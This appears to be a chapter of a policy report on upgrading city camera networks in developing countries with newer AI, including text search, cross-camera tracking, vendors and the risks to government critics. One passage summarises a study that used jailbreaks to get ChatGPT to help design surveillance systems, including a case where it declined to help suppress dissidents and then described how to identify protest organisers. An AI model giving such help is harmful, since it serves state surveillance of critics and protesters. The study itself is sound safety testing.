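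## Adding newer AI to installed camera networks

IBM's software in Davao could find a red car heading north because its programmers had built in labels for colour and direction. Operators could search only for things that had labels. Newer AI models accept searches in ordinary sentences, and they can run on video from cameras that a city installed years ago. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times report that older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones take almost any question. An officer can ask for two men handing over a bag, or for a recently repainted vehicle.

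### Searching video by description

A vision-language model is an AI system trained on pictures and text together. It turns both pictures and sentences into strings of numbers, as facial recognition does with faces. The words "woman in a red hat" and a picture of one produce similar numbers, so software can rank hours of recordings by how well they match the description. An officer still has to check the top-ranked clips.

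The clearest documented use in a developing country is in Punjab, Pakistan. The Punjab Safe Cities Authority developed a tool called "Talk to Camera", which the government began deploying after a child died in an open manhole in Lodhran, according to CW Pakistan's *Punjab Government Rolls Out AI Surveillance System To Improve Public Safety* (2025). *Punjab launches AI-powered smart city system to enhance public safety* (Shahzad, 2025) reports that officers give commands in ordinary language and the software checks thousands of cameras for open manholes, overflowing bins, smoke or "any suspicious activity". After pilots in Lahore and Sheikhupura, the authority said the tool was active across the province.

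Officials are the only source for what the tool can do, and Shahzad gives no count of manholes found or false alarms. The tool can plausibly find open manholes, since people agree on what one looks like. Its accuracy in spotting suspicious activity would be hard even to measure, because people disagree about what looks suspicious.

Police in the Brazilian state of Goiás search footage by a vehicle's colour or a suspect's clothing, according to INTERPOL's *Innovation Snapshots* (2026). This kind of search may be closer to IBM's labels than to free-form questions. The platform began in the city of Luziânia with just over 100 cameras and has spread to more than 30 cities in three states. *Innovation Snapshots* repeats a claim, based on a before-and-after comparison, that violent crime around Luziânia fell by 27% in six months, but INTERPOL does not vouch for the newsletter's contents. The figure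 also helps the vendor, the Brazilian company Pax, raise money. A Pax press release that the newsletter lists as a source has the 27% in its title and announces US$40 million of new investment.

Police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh launched a system called YAKSH at a 2025 conference. Officers can search case records in ordinary language, and the system analyses camera footage, audio and text together, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside Uttar Pradesh Police's Bet on AI-First Policing*. The deployment is therefore better evidence of ordinary-language search in police files than in video.

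São Paulo's technology company, Prodam, acknowledges in its *Plano de Negócio Preliminar da Oportunidade* that people cannot in practice monitor and analyse 40,000 continuous video feeds. It wants to be able to search the footage by clothing colour, vehicle type or direction of movement. The timetable that Prodam (2026) published for choosing a private partner includes a proof-of-concept test, so the city did not yet have the full upgrade in mid-2026.

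### Following one person across cameras

To follow a person, the software has to decide whether the figure leaving one camera's view is the one that enters the next. It can compare clothing, build and walk, and check whether the person had time to cover the distance. If it matches people correctly 95% of the time, the chance that it is still following the right person after ten matches is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). A car is easier to follow because its number plate confirms the match whenever a camera can read it.

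In the best documented case, police in Teresina, Brazil, used a system called SPIA in April 2026 to find a driver who had hit a homeless man, even though her license plate was partly illegible. The account in OECD's *AI Surveillance System Aids Arrest After Hit-and-Run in Teresina* (2026) is an AI-generated summary, so the details deserve some caution.

There is less evidence about tracking people on foot. In countries that import safe city platforms, following a pedestrian across a camera network is so far mostly something suppliers offer. INTERPOL's newsletter mentions that investigators in Goiás can map movements, but gives no case of police following a pedestrian that way. Chinese police have asked suppliers for cameras that "connect human faces with bodies, license plates, and vehicles", according to procurement notices in ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*. The Financial Times report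 that Schneier quotes describes searches for someone who has changed clothes several times in a day, but its example of a satisfied user is a European official.

### Summaries and joined records

A model can also describe what happens in a recording, so an officer can read a summary instead of watching hours of footage. A supplier's marketing page, *AI for Police*, offers software that writes short accounts of events, such as a crowd surging toward an exit after an announcement. There is no documented case of a police force in a developing country using such summaries.

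The nearest examples involve software that finds relevant footage. According to OECD's *AI-Assisted Investigation Leads to Arrest in Goiânia Homicide* (2026), police in Goiânia, Brazil, used an AI tool to analyse video and check it against security databases before arresting a father and son suspected of killing a homeless man. In Bengaluru, India, police credited AI analysis of footage when a patrol reached an abandoned baby within 14 minutes. South First's *Bengaluru police's AI-powered Safe City network is helping solve crimes* reports that a resident's phone call had raised the alarm.

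Cost may be one reason to analyse footage only after an event. Punjab has about 24,000 cameras, so analysing one picture a second from each would mean about two billion pictures a day.

Joining video with police records is documented in Goiás and Uttar Pradesh, but there is no documented case of a country with an imported platform automatically joining video with phone, national identity and social media records. Ugandan officers described adding a photograph from the identity register by hand, and Kenya's link between cameras and identity databases is documented only as an announcement. The documented example is in China, where police can follow foreign journalists through their mobile payments, ticket purchases and social networks. One of DW's sources said that police there no longer need to send two or three cars to follow a journalist.

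Khalid Bencherif argues in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* that the volume of old government files used to protect people, because no secret police had enough staff to read them, and that AI removes this protection. The argument is sound in principle, but he names no African system that uses AI to search a state's old files.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Among other things, misuse was easier when police could access administrative records and when users did not follow the rules meant to keep a human in control. Uganda differs greatly from all six countries, but its auditor found similar conditions there, with 67 bodies having irregular access to the identity register.

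### Who supplies the upgrades

Hikvision and Huawei now sell cameras with built-in computer vision and language models that send alerts about erratic driving or a forming crowd, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. The buyers it describes are police forces in China. Yaodu, in Sichuan, wanted only about 175 cameras with smart video analysis, so an upgrade doesn't have to replace a whole network.

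In January 2024 EDGE Group, a defence conglomerate from the United Arab Emirates and a newer exporter, announced a six-month trial with the São Paulo state government called "Crystal Ball". The trial, which is separate from the city's Smart Sampa, was to cover the city's central districts with smart cameras, drones, AI and a joint command system. EDGE Group said it would then draw up a plan for all of São Paulo.

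In a later partnership announcement from Condor, EDGE's Brazilian subsidiary, the state's security secretary said the collaboration "can bring direct benefits". Neither this announcement nor the first is evidence that the trial caught anyone or reduced crime. In an undergraduate thesis, *Implicações geopolíticas do emprego da inteligência artificial em cenários de segurança*, Figueiredo (2025) argues that such deals deepen Brazil's dependence on foreign technology. EDGE has also signed a letter of intent to supply Ecuador with border security equipment, according to Janes.

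The best documented deployments used domestic software. Punjab's authority wrote its own, Pax is Brazilian, and the Indian company Staqu built YAKSH. Brazil, India and Pakistan all have large pools of programmers, so smaller buyers such as Zambia may find this harder to copy.

Punjab's network grew from three cities to more than 24 in two years, according to *PSCA*, a promotional article (Nagra, 2025). It has since reached every district. *Punjab Safe Cities Authority (PSCA)*, a September 2026 article from the state news agency (Ishtiaq, 2026), reports more than 24,000 cameras in 43 cities. If Lahore still has about 8,000, the other 42 have fewer than 400 each on average.

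Nagra calls the contrast in crime between cities with and without the system the most compelling argument for expansion. This is the right kind of comparison, but he gives no figures for it.

Ishtiaq lists 12 AI systems that the authority developed itself, including facial recognition and number plate recognition. Its managing director told him these systems had significantly reduced reliance on imported technology, which is plausible for software. In 2025 the authority began upgrading nearly 8,000 existing cameras in Lahore, rather than buying new ones, so that they could recognise faces and plates, according to The Express Tribune's *PSCA expands facial, number plate recognition* (2025). Feroze had earlier counted only 600 cameras that recognised faces.

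Pakistan's Punjab province still relies on Chinese hardware and expertise. When Lahore's cameras needed repair, the police had to wait for Huawei's equipment to arrive by ship, The Express Tribune reported. In September 2026 Chinese experts proposed monitoring technology for the province's prisons, under a project worth five billion rupees (roughly US$18 million), according to The Express Tribune's *Punjab jails to get AI-powered security system* (2026).

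### What a buyer still needs from a vendor

Some AI models are open, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own servers. Bencherif says open Chinese models and Israeli tools have made surveillance in African cities much cheaper.

If free models stay close behind the best commercial ones, a police force does not have to buy its most advanced software from the company that sold it the cameras. It still needs cameras, spare parts, network links and servers with enough computing power. It also needs a contract that lets it export video from the vendor's system in a format other software can read. Without that right, it could be unable to use a free model on any of its cameras.

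A model on the police's own servers also needs no connection to a supplier abroad, which removes one route for vendor access. But no company can switch off a copy that a government has already downloaded, even if the government misuses it. By contrast, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was able to ban accounts linked to China in February 2025 after users had worked on a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. IBM's ban on exporting surveillance AI to some countries also matters less once governments can download models.

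### Can ChatGPT help build a surveillance system?

Writing the code that connects a model to thousands of cameras takes engineers, whom Lahore's authority lacked when it depended on Huawei. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), Hussain and Nicholas Vincent, at Simon Fraser University in Canada, tested how far a public chatbot would help. Between March and May 2026, they gave ChatGPT 110 requests through its ordinary website, without logging in. Half were plain requests, and half used jailbreaks, which disguise a request, for example as fiction, to get around a model's safeguards.

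ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones. When the researchers repeated the 22 failed plain requests with a short jailbreak added, eight succeeded. The plain and disguised sets covered different tasks, so the difference between their results does not measure how much the disguises helped.

The plain requests that succeeded included one for hardware and software to match faces live on 500 cameras. ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, assisting with 11 of 12. In one case it declined to help suppress dissidents but then described how AI could identify protest organisers from cameras, phones and social media.

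The researchers developed the requests by trial and error, so the percentages do not estimate how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance in general. One person read and judged the answers, although two AI judges agreed with 84.5% to 95.5% of the judgements. The study did not establish that the designs would work or that ChatGPT offered more than a web search. Hussain expects little benefit for a skilled surveillance engineer but thinks a state with limited technical capacity could gain a meaningful advantage.

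Ecuador's technicians had the source code for their emergency network but never changed it themselves. A model that explains code and suggests changes might have made them less dependent on CEIEC, but it would not have supplied replacement equipment.

### Which failures newer AI relieves

Each new ability helps with some of the failures that earlier buyers met and leaves others untouched:

| Failure | Where | What newer AI could do | What would remain |
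|---|---|---|---|
| Too many screens | Medellín, 69 cameras per operator | Check every feed and show operators a few | People to check the alerts |
| Little use of footage | Lahore | Find a clip in minutes | The caseload and the trip to headquarters |
| Broken cameras | Lahore, central Nairobi | Report a blank picture sooner | Parts, power and repair crews |
| No police response | Islamabad | Very little | Fuel, officers and orders |
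| Outdated warrants | São Paulo | Point out entries that look old | Courts that do not update them |
| Refused complaints | Lahore | Very little | Police who want low figures |

AI is best suited to relieving operators, but how much operators can watch may not be what limits a network's effect on crime. Medellín's cameras seem to have deterred thieves even when operators could watch few of the feeds, so software that monitors the feeds better will add little deterrence. It could still help catch people.

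The gain for investigators also looks small. A Lahore investigator had about 171 cases in 2023. If he used footage in 7% of them, the rate for street crime, and each search saved him half a day, he would save about six days a year. He would save more if easier searches led him to use footage more often, but his caseload would stay the same.

Feroze found no predictive software in Lahore in 2024, but the authority has since introduced "Punjab Emergency AI" to identify crime hot spots, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *AI Systems to Assist Lahore Police in Predicting Crimes*. The predictions of such software can only be as accurate as the crime records it uses. If a police station turns robbery victims away, the software will rate that station's area as safe and may send patrols elsewhere.

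Models also make errors when analyzing images. In São Paulo, wrong or doubtful face matches led guards to take 59 people to a police station in one year. Searching footage for a described event will also produce errors, and dark streets and dirty lenses would presumably cause more.

Even a small error rate can produce many false alerts across a large network. Suppose software checks one picture from each of Punjab's 24,000 cameras and wrongly reports something suspicious in 1% of them. Each round of checks would produce 240 false alerts, or 5,760 a day if the software ran hourly. Operators would then be working through alerts instead of watching screens. Errors matter much less when an officer searches footage after a known robbery, because the officer looks at a few likely clips and can discard the wrong ones.

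### Watching a few hundred critics

Cutting street crime depends on many steps working. A camera has to film the robbery, the victim has to report it, a patrol has to arrive or an investigator has to find time, and a court has to accept the evidence. Watching a few hundred known critics probably requires much less. This is an inference from how the systems work and fail, and no study has measured it.

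Broken cameras matter less with newer AI. If one camera in five works, as in central Nairobi, a robbery in view of a single camera has a 20% chance of being recorded. A critic who passes ten cameras on the way to work has an 89% chance of being recorded by at least one, if the failures are scattered at random, and can be recorded again on the same trip the next day.

The list of faces is also short, so there are few false alerts. At one false match per million comparisons, checking 100,000 passers-by a day against 300 names would produce about 30 false alerts a day, which one officer could check. This kind of surveillance doesn't depend on victims filing complaints or patrols arriving quickly, and an intelligence agency that only wants to know whom a politician meets doesn't have to convince a judge.

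Newer AI might change little for well-known politicians. In Kenya, Uganda and Zambia the authorities found critics through phones, public posts and ordinary police work, so they could already watch a few hundred people without better cameras. Newer AI could matter more for the thousands of unknown people who attend politicians' rallies, whom no agency has the staff to follow. Prodam's plan for São Paulo includes sorting security data by event, and demonstrations are one of its examples. But tracking thousands of marchers would need many working cameras and produce many false matches, so the advantage over ordinary policing would shrink as the number of people tracked grew.

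Written searches could also make misuse easier to prove. In Quito, Mario Pazmiño had only a camera's position to support his claim that the government had watched him. If a system stored every query with the officer's name, an auditor could see what police had searched for. That would help only if the auditor was independent and the police could not delete the log.
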